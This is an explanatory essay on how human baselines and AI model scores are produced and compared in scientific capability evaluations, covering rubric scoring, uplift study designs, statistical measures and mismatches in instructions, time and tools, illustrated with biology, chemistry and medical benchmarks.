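# Comparability of human and model scores in scientific capability evaluations

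## How a human score and a model score are produced and compared

A scientific capability evaluation tests how well an AI model, or a person with access to one, does scientific tasks such as interpreting data, planning an experiment or finding the fault in a laboratory procedure. AI companies, government institutes and academic groups run these tests to track how useful models are becoming to researchers and, especially in biology and chemistry, to judge whether a model could help someone cause harm. A score of 40% means little unless you know how hard the test was, so evaluators compare it with a human baseline, the score of a defined group of people on the same test. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions written by experts with doctorates. GPT-4 scored 39% on it in November 2023, against an expert baseline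 of 70%, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later.

Other evaluations measure uplift, which is how much access to AI improves human performance. Evaluators let some people use AI models, limit others to ordinary internet access, and compare the results. Not everyone uses "uplift" this way. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI rarely uses the term, and then only for a change from one model version to the next, with no human participants.

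Each kind of evaluation reports the gap between a human score and a model score as its headline result. This gap is a fact about AI, as readers take it to be, only if both sets of answers went through the same process to become scores.

### From a question to a score

This section follows one answer through the benchmark that Wang and colleagues built at OpenAI. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method. The process starts with the task text. For the research half of the benchmark, 45 scientists wrote problems of the kind a doctoral researcher meets in the middle of a project, each meant to take at least three to five hours. Each problem's text gives some background and lists the points an answer has to address.

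Then come the permitted resources. For a model these are the tools it can call and the amount of computation it can spend before it answers. For a person they are hours, reference works, internet access and perhaps colleagues. The answer itself is a piece of writing, often long, and no simple answer key can settle whether it is right. A rubric does that work: a list of criteria, each with points attached, which in this benchmark add up to ten and cover intermediate reasoning as well as the conclusion. A grader reads the answer against the rubric. Wang and colleagues use an autograder, a language model (GPT-5) that takes the place of a human marker. The rubric score is then

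score = points earned ÷ points available

so that six points out of ten make 60%. Some rubrics also deduct points for faults. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports, the deductions enter the top of the fraction while the bottom counts only the positive points. An answer that earns seven points out of ten and incurs a two-point penalty ends at 50%.

The last step, aggregation, turns many scores into one. Wang and colleagues count an answer as a success if it earns at least seven points, and they note that one could average the points instead. Scores of 9 and 3 average 60%, as do scores of 6 and 6, but the seven-point rule gives the first pair a success rate of 50% and the second pair zero. *InclusionMed* (2026) puts five medical benchmarks on a common scale from 0 to 100, although one averages partial credit and another gives credit for a case only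 if the model passes every checkpoint. A model with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent checkpoints would average 80% with partial credit but about 33% under the all-or-nothing rule.

### Four arms and three comparisons

An arm is a group of answers produced under one condition. Studies of AI in science use four arms: experts, novices without AI (the control arm), novices with AI (the treatment arm), and a model alone. Few studies include all four, but *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) does for some of its eight sets of biology tasks. Its novices had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. One of the eight sets is the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, in which test-takers must select every correct statement from a list.

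| Arm | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 31.0% | 15 to 30 minutes per question, any resource except language models and colleagues |
| Novices without AI (control) | 10.4% | up to 1.5 hours per task, internet |
| Novices with AI (treatment) | 41.3% | up to 1.5 hours per task, internet and several models |
| Models alone, average | 41.1% | one prompt, no worked examples |

Comparing treatment with control measures how much AI access adds to what a given kind of person can do, which here is 30.9 percentage points. The comparison is strongest when access is assigned at random, because researchers can then attribute a difference in outcomes to the intervention rather than to existing differences between the groups (*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, 2026, glossary). Zhang and colleagues used random assignment only for the coding and long-form tasks.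 On tests like this one, ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, which holds personal ability steady but is a weaker safeguard than random assignment.

Comparing AI-assisted novices with unassisted experts tests whether AI can bring an untrained person up to the level of a trained one. On this test, the novices scored 10.3 points higher. Expertise can't be randomly assigned, so the two groups differ in much besides AI use. In this study, novices could also spend at least three times as long on a question as experts could, which may explain part of their lead.

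Comparing experts with the model alone shows whether the model answers test questions as well as professionals do, while comparing assisted novices with the model alone shows whether the person adds anything. On the pathogen test the person added almost nothing, and on a test of molecular biology methods assisted novices scored 25.3%, about half the 49.2% that models scored alone. The size of the gap also depends on which model score is used. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, assisted novices scored 27.8%, which was 17.1 points above the average for models alone (10.7%) but 6.7 points above the best model (21.1%).

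Besides time limits and the choice of model, the human and model arms differed in task text, resources, answers, rubric and aggregation. In the study's Long-Form Virology exercise, the human participants received a published paper central to the task, while the models had to find the literature themselves. Two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and every refusal counted as a zero in the average. On one part, the models' instructions contained a passage that was missing from the human instructions, and the rubric had seven criteria for people and ten for models. The study openly reports these differences. Graders can also differ, as when human experts mark one arm and an autograder marks the other.

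### Difference, ratio and odds ratio

Suppose the control arm scores 10% and the treatment arm 30%. The difference is 20 percentage points, and the ratio is 3. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which is 10 ÷ 90 = 0.111 for control and 30 ÷ 70 = 0.429 for treatment. The odds ratio is 0.429 ÷ 0.111, or about 3.9.

The ratio of two scores is close to their odds ratio when successes are rare, but the two diverge as scores rise. A move from 50% to 75% has a ratio of 1.5 and an odds ratio of 3. This difference causes trouble when someone reports an odds ratio as if it were a ratio. Zhang and colleagues report as their headline finding that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than controls, but the confidence interval they give, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. Their adjusted accuracies are about 5% for controls and just over 17% for novices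 with AI, which is a ratio of about 3.5 or a gain of about 12 percentage points. The odds ratio, the ratio and the gain in points all correctly describe the same result, but they leave rather different impressions.

The three measures also react differently to a scoring fault. Suppose the control arm's true score is 15%, but a flaw in its instructions lowers its measured score to 10% while the treatment arm stays at 30%. The difference grows from 15 points to 20, the ratio from 2 to 3, and the odds ratio from 2.4 to 3.9. When the control arm scores low, as it often does on hard science tasks, losing a few points can raise the ratio by half.

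### Random error and mismatch

Some of the gap between two scores is always due to chance, such as which people signed up, which questions they drew, and how a grader judged a borderline sentence. This random error can widen or narrow the gap, and it shrinks as more answers are collected. A mismatch is any difference between arms in instructions, conditions, criteria or grading, other than the one under study. It biases the comparison in the same direction every time, so collecting more answers does not remove it.

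More data can make a mismatch more misleading. Suppose two arms have the same true score of 50%, but a mismatch lowers one arm's measured score by 5 points. With 100 right-or-wrong answers in each arm, the 95% confidence interval around the 5-point gap is about 14 points either way, so the result is inconclusive. With 10,000 answers in each arm, the margin falls to about 1.4 points, and the gap becomes statistically significant even though the true scores are equal. Confidence intervals, including the one around the 4.16 above, account only for random error.

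Common measures of grader accuracy combine consistent errors with errors that average out, so the two are easy to confuse. Mean squared error, the average of the squared distance between a grader's marks and the reference marks, is 4 both for a grader who is always two points too generous and for one who is two points too high half the time and two points too low the other half. Only the second grader's errors cancel out over a large set of answers. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a comparison of autograders with expert markers on mathematical solutions, describes case studies in which the autograder erred like the generous grader. The experts required the steps in the rubric, while the autograder gave credit to work that looked plausible or reached the right answer, in two cases after correctly identifying the student's key error. If such a grader marks both human and model answers and is equally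 generous to both, much of the comparison still holds. If it marks only one set, its generosity becomes part of the gap between the scores.

Mismatches affect a comparison in two ways. Some lower or raise one arm's score on a task that otherwise stays the same, as when people lose points because an instruction is missing. If one knows the size of the loss, one can add it back. Other mismatches change what the task measures. Participants in the virology exercise received the key paper, which, as Zhang and colleagues say, turned a test of finding and applying the literature into a test of reading. Both human arms had the paper, so the comparison between them is fair, but only for reading a supplied paper. It showed no significant effect of AI (58.2% for control, 53.4% for treatment). Nobody can work out from those scores how the same people would have done at the search, because nobody observed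 them searching.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adopts a scheme from the social sciences that separates these problems into types of validity. Statistical conclusion validity covers the precision of an estimate, internal validity covers whether AI access caused the difference, and construct validity covers whether the score reflects the ability of interest. A test can miss part of that ability (construct underrepresentation) or reward something else, such as the fluent, wordy prose that AI supplies (construct-irrelevant variance). A study can do well on one type of validity and badly on another.

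### Identical treatment and fair treatment

The treatment and control arms should be run under identical conditions, since both consist of people and only AI access should differ between them. Using identical conditions for people and models, however, can worsen the mismatches it is meant to fix.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows or can do, and performance, which is what it does on a given occasion under that occasion's constraints. Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats unsupported than at one in which it rests on a surface. This suggests that they expect the unsupported object to fall, and that they drop toys only because they lack motor control. Giving babies and adults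 the same toy-holding test would therefore be a misleading way to compare what they know about gravity.

Image classifiers confidently give certain patterns of visual noise labels that no person would, such as "crossword puzzle". But the classifiers have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a short list of such labels, people tended to pick the machine's answer more often than chance would predict. Other researchers had concluded that people recognise a shrinking fragment of a picture until it reaches a critical size and then abruptly fail, while machines decline gradually. People and machines had seen the same fragments, but the researchers had selected them using human viewers. When fragments were selected for the machine instead, it also failed abruptly.

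Accommodation does not always remove a difference between humans and machines. Firestone also describes nine image networks that stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. The task uses two labels and simple pictures and does not obviously favour either side, so this failure is much better evidence of a missing ability than a failure under unequal conditions would be. His cases come from image recognition, mostly with systems that are now old, and they apply to written scientific answers only by analogy, though the analogy is plausible. One chemistry problem in the OpenAI benchmark asks for molecular structures in a line of text, and its answer key records them as machine-readable strings and systematic names. A chemist would draw these structures, so a person who knows the chemistry but has never practised the notation could lose the marks.

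In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) advise researchers who compare human and machine performance to account for differences between human and machine cognition in the design, match the trials given to each, and follow the ordinary standards of psychology research, including a pilot to check that participants understand the task. In their own experiment, 134 people and an image classifier had to recognise a new class of object from a single example. The objects were computer-generated nonsense shapes, so that people could not draw on past experience. People also saw blurred reminders of the earlier images, because the classifier stores its examples perfectly and the experiment was not meant to test memory. On hard trials, people identified the new class 70.4% of the time and the classifier 36.7%. Cowley and colleagues concede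 that some participants may have matched the test picture directly against the blurred reminders instead of generalising from what they had learned, in which case the reminders gave them part of the answer.

If humans and models are tested under fair rather than identical conditions, evaluators must show that each difference in treatment removes an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. Explaining a notation to a chemist easily meets that standard, but handing someone the key paper in a test of literature search does not, because finding the paper is part of the task. Evaluators have tended to be stricter with one side than the other. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that AI researchers scrutinise machine performance closely but rarely question how the human comparison group was selected and scored, and he warns against measuring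 machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Biology evaluations can just as easily underestimate human ability, by treating what experts can do in half an hour per question as the full extent of their expertise. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting checklist for AI companies' chemical and biological benchmark tests, ask evaluators to report how they elicited the best human performance and every difference between the human test and the AI one.

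A model that refuses to answer scores zero. That score is correct if the evaluator wants to measure performance, meaning what an ordinary user would get from the model today. If the evaluator wants to measure capability, the refusal gets in the way of measuring it, and the zero should be left out of any average that will be compared with a human score.

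## A documented case: participants graded on seven criteria, models on ten

The Long-Form Virology exercise, in which Zhang and colleagues counted refusals as zeros, is also a well-documented example of human and model arms graded by different rubrics. It is a long planning problem done entirely on a computer. Participants had two hours to read the supplied paper, then worked through six parts in order, with one hour for Part 1 and up to two hours for each of the others, for a total of up to 13 hours. The study lists 15 participants for the exercise, all novices in biology with some background in science or engineering.

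Four models did the same six parts without a human: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from the first half of 2025. Each model attempted each part ten times, for a total of 240 attempts.

In Part 6, three of the ten rubric criteria check one further detail of the design. The researchers requested that detail in the models' prompt but accidentally left the request out of the human prompt. They therefore scored people on the other seven criteria and models on all ten.

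Dropping the three criteria for people was sensible. A participant who met five of the seven criteria that the prompt covered, and none of the other three, would score 71% on seven criteria but only 50% on ten, a 21-point loss due solely to the missing instruction. Grading people on ten criteria could only have lowered their scores, but grading people on seven and models on ten could favour either side. The models' score is too high for a comparison with people if models did better on the three extra criteria than on the other seven, and too low if they did worse.

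Each score is a fair mark for what that group was asked to do, but the two groups were asked to do different tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they write that strict parity would require re-grading the models' answers under the seven-criterion rubric or collecting new data. If the graders kept a separate mark for each criterion, re-grading would only require leaving the marks for the three extra criteria out of the total.

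### How far the missing criteria can move the score

Even without those separate marks, one can work out how much the mismatch could matter. Assume that all ten criteria carry equal weight, and let m be the fraction of them that a model meets in Part 6. The model then meets 10m criteria. Some number of these, k, belong to the three that the human rubric lacks, so

score on seven criteria = (10m − k) ÷ 7

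The score is lowest when k is 3 and highest when k is 0, so it lies between (10m − 3) ÷ 7 and 10m ÷ 7. It also cannot be below 0 or above 1.

The study's part-by-part chart covers only the two human groups, so the values of m used here are illustrative. A model with m = 0.60 meets six of the ten criteria. Its score on the seven shared criteria could range from 0.43 (three of seven), if it meets all three extra criteria, to 0.86 (six of seven), if it meets none of them.

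That is a wide range for one part, but the total varies less. If we also assume that the six parts count equally, which fits the study's description of a model's overall score as an average across the tasks, the total changes by a sixth as much as the Part 6 score.

| Part 6 score on ten criteria (m, illustrative) | Possible score on seven criteria | Possible change in the six-part total |
|---|---|---|
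| 0.20 | 0 to 0.29 | −0.03 to +0.01 |
| 0.30 | 0 to 0.43 | −0.05 to +0.02 |
| 0.60 | 0.43 to 0.86 | −0.03 to +0.04 |
| 0.70 | 0.57 to 1 | −0.02 to +0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.86 to 1 | −0.01 to +0.02 |

The three criteria carry 30% of the marks in Part 6, so whatever the value of m, the Part 6 score can't move by more than 0.30, and the total can't move by more than 0.05. For other weights, the limit on the total is the missing criteria's share of the part multiplied by the part's share of the total. If the three criteria carried half the marks in Part 6, the limit would be 0.5 × 1/6, or about 0.08.

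The ends of these ranges are extreme cases. A model that meets the three extra criteria as often as the other seven gets the same score on either rubric. The real change is probably well inside the range, but the study doesn't show whether the extra criteria raised or lowered the models' scores.

Scores for individual attempts would further narrow the range of possible averages on the seven criteria. Suppose a model averages 0.60 on the ten criteria because half its attempts meet all of them and the other half meet two. On the seven criteria, the perfect attempts score 1 and the weak ones score between 0 and 0.29, so the model's average is between 0.50 and 0.64. Without the individual scores, it could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.86.

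The extra request may also have changed what the models wrote about the rest of Part 6, for instance by giving them a hint or taking up space in the answer. Re-grading would not remove that effect, but collecting new answers to the shorter prompt would.

### Refusals scored as zero

Refusals can move the models' average much further than the rubric can. Zhang and colleagues say that the two models that refused most or all prompts materially lowered the average. If models refuse a share q of the prompts and score a on average when they do answer, then

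average score = (1 − q) × a

Suppose two of four models answer every prompt and average 0.60, while the other two refuse every prompt and score zero. The average across the four is 0.30. If the two that refused had instead answered a fifth of the prompts, averaging 0.60 on those, the overall average would still be only 0.36.

In the first case, refusals lower the models' average score by 0.30, about seven times the largest change that the rubric could make at m = 0.60. They also reverse the ranking, because novices with AI scored 0.534, below the 0.60 of the models that answered but well above the 0.30 average. The rubric mismatch alone would leave the answering models between 0.57 and 0.64, still ahead of the assisted novices. It could, however, change whether they rank above or below the control arm, which scored 0.582.

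The more prompts the models refuse, the less the choice of rubric affects their average score, because a refusal scores zero on either seven or ten criteria. With half the attempts refused, the possible change in the average shrinks to between −0.01 and +0.02.

According to the appendix, assisted novices outperformed the average model on this exercise. This is very weak evidence of what the models can do. If two models refused everything and the other two answered perfectly, the average would be 0.50, and the assisted novices would still score higher.

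Zhang and colleagues removed from the denominator the three criteria on which people gave no answer, but when a model gave no answer to a prompt, they kept it in the denominator as a zero. Both choices favour people. The different treatment has some justification, since the researchers caused the first gap and the models caused the second. But zero is only the lowest score a missing answer could have earned, so it may understate a model's capability. In the example with two refusing models, the average over all four models could be between 0.30 and 0.80, depending on what those two would have written.

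Leaving refusals out of the average can mislead too, if a model refuses only some parts. Suppose a model would average 0.80 on three easy parts and 0.40 on three hard ones, but refuses the hard ones. Its average is 0.80 if refusals are left out and 0.40 if they count as zeros, but it would have averaged 0.60 if it had answered all six parts. A fair comparison with people would use human scores on the three parts the model answered.

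Models also refused prompts on other tests in the study, and even a few refusals can matter when two scores are close. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, assisted novices led the average model by 0.2 percentage points. If refusals counted as zero there too, one refusal in every 200 prompts would be enough to produce that lead.

### The supplied paper

People were also given the key paper and two hours to read it, which should favour them, but perhaps not by much. The models had web access and other tools, and Zhang and colleagues report that they consistently found and cited suitable literature. Those that answered therefore had sources to work from, though not necessarily the key paper.

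The effect of having the paper has no tight limit, unlike the effect of the rubric difference. The three extra criteria affect a known share of the marks in one part, whereas the paper could help with any criterion in any of the six parts. Rerunning the models with the paper would measure its effect directly.

### The comparison between the two human groups

None of these faults biases the comparison between novices with and without AI. Both groups read the same incomplete prompt, had the same paper and were graded on the same seven criteria in Part 6. The control arm scored slightly higher (0.582 against 0.534), but the difference was not statistically significant.

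The omission narrows what the comparison covers, because the study could not have detected it if AI was especially useful for the missing detail. The possible effect is again small. Suppose the two groups did equally well on the seven criteria, every assisted novice would have met all three missing ones, and no control participant would have met any. The treatment arm would then gain 0.05 on the control arm over the whole exercise, which would bring the two groups almost exactly level.

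The groups scored the same on Part 1, the control arm did better on Parts 2, 3 and 5, and the treatment arm did significantly better on Part 4. On average, the control arm scored higher over these five parts, so the absence of a measured benefit from AI does not depend on the faulty Part 6.

The groups were too small to show that AI made no difference. If, for illustration, individual scores had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and each group had 15 people, the 95% margin around the difference would be about 18 points either way. The measured 5-point deficit would then be compatible with anything from a 23-point loss to a 13-point gain.

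Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit from AI to the supplied paper. This fits a note by one control participant, printed in the study as a randomly chosen example, who felt that AI was less necessary here than on other tasks because there was little information to retrieve. Scale Labs, which ran the study with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and academic researchers, gives the same explanation in its public summary. The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it, since no novices did the exercise without the paper.

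### An inconsistent count, and the later accounts of the study

The appendix describes Long-Form Virology as one of two benchmarks on which assisted novices outperformed the average model. The main text names two others, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and Humanity's Last Exam, which would make three. Perhaps the appendix counts the 0.2-point lead on the pathogen test as a tie.

Of the three leads, only the one on Humanity's Last Exam is clearly too large for refusals to explain easily. Models would have had to refuse more than 60% of the prompts for the resulting zeros to account for the whole 17-point gap. On the virology exercise, two models refusing most or all prompts could easily account for the lead.

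Neither of the study's later public accounts reports a correction. The abstract that Zhang and colleagues published for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a longer title but the same headline figures, and it mentions neither re-graded answers nor new data. An abstract has little room for such details, so this is weak evidence that nobody made the correction. The summary by Scale Labs attributes the virology exercise's unusual result to the supplied paper alone. That is reasonable for the comparison between the two human groups, which the omission did not bias. But the summary does not mention the different rubrics or the zeros for refusals, both of which matter when comparing those groups with the models.

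## Differences in instructions, information and working conditions

Zhang and colleagues gave humans and models different question text by leaving a request out of the human prompt. The two arms can also differ in the information they are given about the marking, the help they have and the time they are allowed. The table lists ten conditions, with a common mismatch in each and the arm it favours.

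| Condition | Common mismatch | Favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question text | One arm's prompt lacks a passage | The arm with the full text | The other arm loses points for things nobody asked it to do |
| Required parts | Only one arm is told to give, say, a cause and a remedy | The arm that is told | Rubrics often give points for each part |
| Expected length | Nobody states a length, and the rubric rewards coverage | Usually models | Models tend to write at length, while professionals tend to be brief |
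| Knowledge of the criteria | One arm's instructions echo the marking rules | That arm | It can aim its answer at the points |
| Examples and practice | People get a warm-up and models do not | People | They learn what the question is after |
| Reference material | Only people get a key document | People | They have less to find |
| Tools | Models work without code or search | People | People can count on paper or look things up |
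| Time | One group has longer per question | The group with longer | It can read, check and revise |
| Number of attempts | Evaluators keep the best of several model answers | Models | Some attempts succeed by luck |
| Pay | Pay does not depend on the quality of the answer | Models | People may rush or give up |

Knowing which arm a mismatch favours is often enough to judge a result. If it favours the lower-scoring arm, the lead is probably larger than it looks. If it favours the higher-scoring arm, some or all of the lead may come from the mismatch.

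### Examples and practice

In a well-known early case, Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on nested sentences like "the keys that the man by the doors holds are rusty", where each verb has to agree with a noun that isn't the nearest one. People did better. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no explanation of the task. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) reports that when Lampinen re-tested models with a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any that people had been tested on.

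The models in that dispute are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. It matters for method because a few lines of examples overturned a published ranking. It doesn't prove that the new conditions were equal, since nobody can say how many examples in a prompt are equivalent to one training session for a person. Examples can also raise a model's score by helping it use shallow shortcuts. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that high accuracy does not establish an ability if researchers haven't ruled out such shortcuts.

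Lampinen gave the models something like the people's warm-up, whereas Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, tested people without one. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each participant answered one test item before seeing four control items, with no feedback, and the models got the same test items. Some items came with a proper description of the task, some with an irrelevant remark, some with instructions for a different task, and some with no instruction. The researchers scored every answer as a judgment of whether the second sentence followed from the first.

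People did no worse with an irrelevant instruction than with a proper one, although earlier work had assumed, without testing anyone, that they would. With a stray remark about Middle English between the two sentences, people scored 0.79 and the four models between 0.67 and 0.83. When the instruction was for a different task, such as judging whether the two sentences meant the same, people followed it and so scored badly on the hidden task. Two older models, T0++ and Flan-T5, tended to do the hidden task anyway, as did GPT-3.5 to a lesser extent. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 behaved more like people.

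In a small pilot in the same paper, participants worked through 32 items in a row, and some were told after each item whether the researchers had marked their answer right. One person, told to judge paraphrases, worked out from this feedback that the researchers were scoring something else, and changed strategy. A participant with the same instruction and no feedback kept judging paraphrases and scored much lower. Only eight people received feedback, so this is more an illustration than a measurement. Still, it means that two arms with identical instructions can end up doing different tasks if only one gets feedback.

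Webson and colleagues had doubts about their own main design, calling the one-item condition "perhaps even contrived" because people rarely learn a task that way and most psychology experiments include familiarisation trials. They agree with Lampinen that giving examples is probably the better way to find out what a model can do, though they would not ignore results obtained without examples. The case for adding practice seems even stronger for scientific tests, because an expert who misreads an unfamiliar question format can answer wrongly despite knowing the chemistry or biology.

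Unclear instructions may also lower scores more in the weaker arm. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) compares demanding and easy ways of testing the same ability, such as asking a model which of two sentences is grammatical versus checking which one it assigns a higher probability. The paper argues that the added demands hurt less capable models more, as developmental psychologists had found with younger children. If novice adults follow the same pattern, which the paper did not test, a confusing prompt would lower a novice's score more than an expert's and exaggerate the gap between them.

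In Zhang and colleagues' study, the ten people who took the short tests each did dozens of tasks over two months, which gave them time to get used to the formats, while the models answered without any worked examples. This practice gives the people some advantage over the models, but it should have helped both human arms about equally because the same people worked in both. Some participants in the study also had experience evaluating or prompting language models, which could have made AI access more useful to them than to a typical novice.

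### Reference material and tools

On Humanity's Last Exam, the test on which assisted novices beat even the best model, people had up to four hours per question and could search the web, whereas the models answered from a single prompt. A few participants also found exam questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early. Extra time, web access and leaked questions would each favour the novices, so their lead may not be a sign, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended problems. The comparison also used only 18 questions, and the novices' score of 27.8% matches five correct answers.

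It can be hard to decide whether withholding a tool is unfair or part of the test. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter-pattern puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so MNO becomes what?" Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models' scores fell when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models of the time did unreliably unless they could run code. People also had to keep track of positions, but they could look back at the alphabet on the page.

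Who is right depends on the claim being made. If the claim is about analogy, the models should have a tool for counting, because difficulty with counting is unrelated to the ability being tested. If the claim is about what a model does unaided, the failure is relevant evidence. The same question arises in scientific tests whenever a calculation or a database search is one step of a longer problem.

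### Time

Zhang and colleagues gave experts 15 to 30 minutes a question and novices up to an hour and a half, on the pathogen test and two others. Models answered all three in one pass.

| Test | Experts | Novices with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31.0% | 41.3% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.2% | 27.7% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.5% | 25.3% |

The experts scored higher on the molecular biology test despite having less time, so the time difference can't explain that result. It may help explain why they scored lower on two other tests.

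Time alone did not make up for missing expertise. Novices without AI had as long as those with it, but scored only 5.1% on the virology test. Time seems to have helped novices with AI more. The researchers asked participants for their best guess every 30 minutes. Scores hardly changed over the session for novices without AI, while novices with AI improved on most tests, including the pathogen test. Part of their lead over the experts on that test may have arisen after the experts' time limit. Comparing the novices' half-hourly guesses with the experts' final answers would show how much of it did.

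Participants could stop before the hour and a half was up if they had made no progress since the last checkpoint, so the real difference in working time was probably smaller than the limits suggest. It's unclear what experts would have done with another hour. Half an hour leaves little time to read papers, so their limit may have lowered their scores most on questions that require looking something up.

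Computation is the closest equivalent to time for a model. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can limit its length. Millière and Rathkopf cite work in which a larger limit raised scores on hard mathematics and science questions, and they warn against treating a failure under a small limit as proof that the model lacks the ability. "One pass" can therefore mean anything from a quick answer to the equivalent of long deliberation. Readers need the computation limit to interpret a model's score, just as they need the time limit to interpret a human's.

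### Attempts and pay

Repeated attempts do not inflate a model's score if evaluators average the results, but they do if evaluators keep only the best one. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt still averages 30% over ten attempts, but it has a 97% chance of solving the problem at least once. Comparing that 97% with the scores of people who submit one answer would greatly overstate the model's relative performance. People who can revise their work, as the novices could between checkpoints, get something like extra attempts, but they have to choose their final answer without knowing which version is right.

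Pay affects only the human arms. Zhang and colleagues paid participants $50 an hour for coding tasks and $28 an hour for the others. They say that most participants on the written tasks had no performance incentives, which they count as a safeguard against cheating. Without such incentives, participants also had little reason to persist with hard questions, and the study allowed them to stop when they felt stuck. If participants gave up more often without AI, the control arm's scores would be too low and uplift would look too large. This is only a possibility, because the study didn't measure effort.

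Paying by the task gives workers a reason to rush. Webson and colleagues paid online workers 50 cents plus 10 cents for each correct answer, and excluded 93 participants who had finished too fast to be credible. Without this check, careless answers would have lowered the human baseline.

### A near-matched design

*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to giving people and models the same test. It has 756 questions about real laboratory situations. Each presents evidence, such as a photograph or an instrument reading, and asks what has happened or what to do next. For the human comparison, the researchers chose 100 questions on organic synthesis and recruited five undergraduates and five PhD participants, all with hands-on laboratory experience.

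People and models saw the same text and images. Neither could use outside resources, and the people worked alone. Two language models marked every answer from 0 to 3, using the same rubric and marking instructions. Li and colleagues had checked these two models against human experts.

Undergraduates averaged 31.0% and PhD participants 45.9%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 43.7%, just ahead of GPT-5.5 at 43.5%. Four of the five PhD participants beat both models. But with only five people, the 95% margin around the PhD average is about 3.7 points either way, and that range includes both models' scores. The undergraduate average is more than 12 points below the best model's score, and variation between participants can't easily explain a gap that large.

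When Li and colleagues replaced the questions' images with images from other questions of the same type, the average score of eight models fell from 37.5% to 19.3%. If either the human participants or the models had received unreadable images, their scores could easily have fallen by more than the 2.2 points that separate the PhD participants from the best model.

The models and people still received different instructions for answering. The models had to address each sub-question, give one main cause and its best solution for each, avoid listing alternatives, and be accurate, professional and concise. If a question asked "why", they had to give only the core reason with the answer. People received looser instructions to be direct and concise, make the judgement the question asked for, and address each part if there were several. Li and colleagues do not report telling people to name only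 one cause or to add a solution.

This matters because the graders scored only the first substantive claim in an answer and ignored later alternatives, unless these contradicted the first claim, changed the final recommendation or introduced a danger. A chemist who writes "it could be A, but more likely B" risks being graded on A. The instruction to give one main cause helps models avoid this mistake. The request for a solution may also help them, since an answer often needs one to get full marks.

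Other parts of the same instruction could lower the models' scores. Some full-mark answers include supporting evidence or a step to verify the diagnosis, and a model told to leave out "redundant details" may omit them. On balance, the instruction probably favours the models, but Li and colleagues did not test this by giving both groups the same wording.

A small effect would matter because the 2.2-point gap equals only 6.6 marks out of 300. If the looser instruction lowered each PhD participant's score by two marks on three or four questions, their true lead over the best model would be about twice the measured one. If instead the models' instruction lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by as much, the lead would disappear.

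The models received each question in a separate request with no memory of the others, while people answered all 100. Thirty of the questions were about thin-layer chromatography, so people could have learned from the repetition or grown tired of it. Li and colleagues do not report a time limit or any payment for participants. They allowed models up to ten tries at a question, but only when a request failed or came back empty, so no model could retry a question it had answered incorrectly.

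### Physicians' answers in HealthBench

In LabOPBench, humans and models both give short answers. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, doctors have to write as a chatbot would. It has 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria, which cover completeness and communication as well as accuracy. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians. It also includes OpenAI's warning that doctors do not normally write chat-style answers to medical questions, so the format may suit models better.

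The Decoder does not report whether the physicians knew the criteria or what length they were told to aim for, and both affect how to interpret the scores. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, four of them essential to the patient's safety. A doctor who covers those four in three sentences scores 40%, and a model that covers seven in a page scores 70%. If the doctor knew that the rubric also rewarded background and follow-up advice, the gap reflects a difference in knowledge or effort. Otherwise, much of it may reflect a different idea of what a reply should contain.

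One result fits the second explanation. In tests from September 2024, physicians who edited a model's answer improved it, while physicians who wrote without help scored lowest of all. The physicians who edited evidently had medical knowledge to add. Unlike the unaided physicians, they also had a draft that showed how long and how broad a reply could be. The comparison can't separate the effect of that hint from the effect of the draft's medical content.

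HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's 2026 successor to HealthBench, gives physicians much better conditions. According to the abstract, as reposted by Wizwand, they had unlimited time and web access, and OpenAI matched them to tasks in their specialty. *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a medical AI system, lists their score as 0.437 over all 525 tasks. If a model beats this baseline, the reason is not that the physicians were rushed or working outside their specialty.

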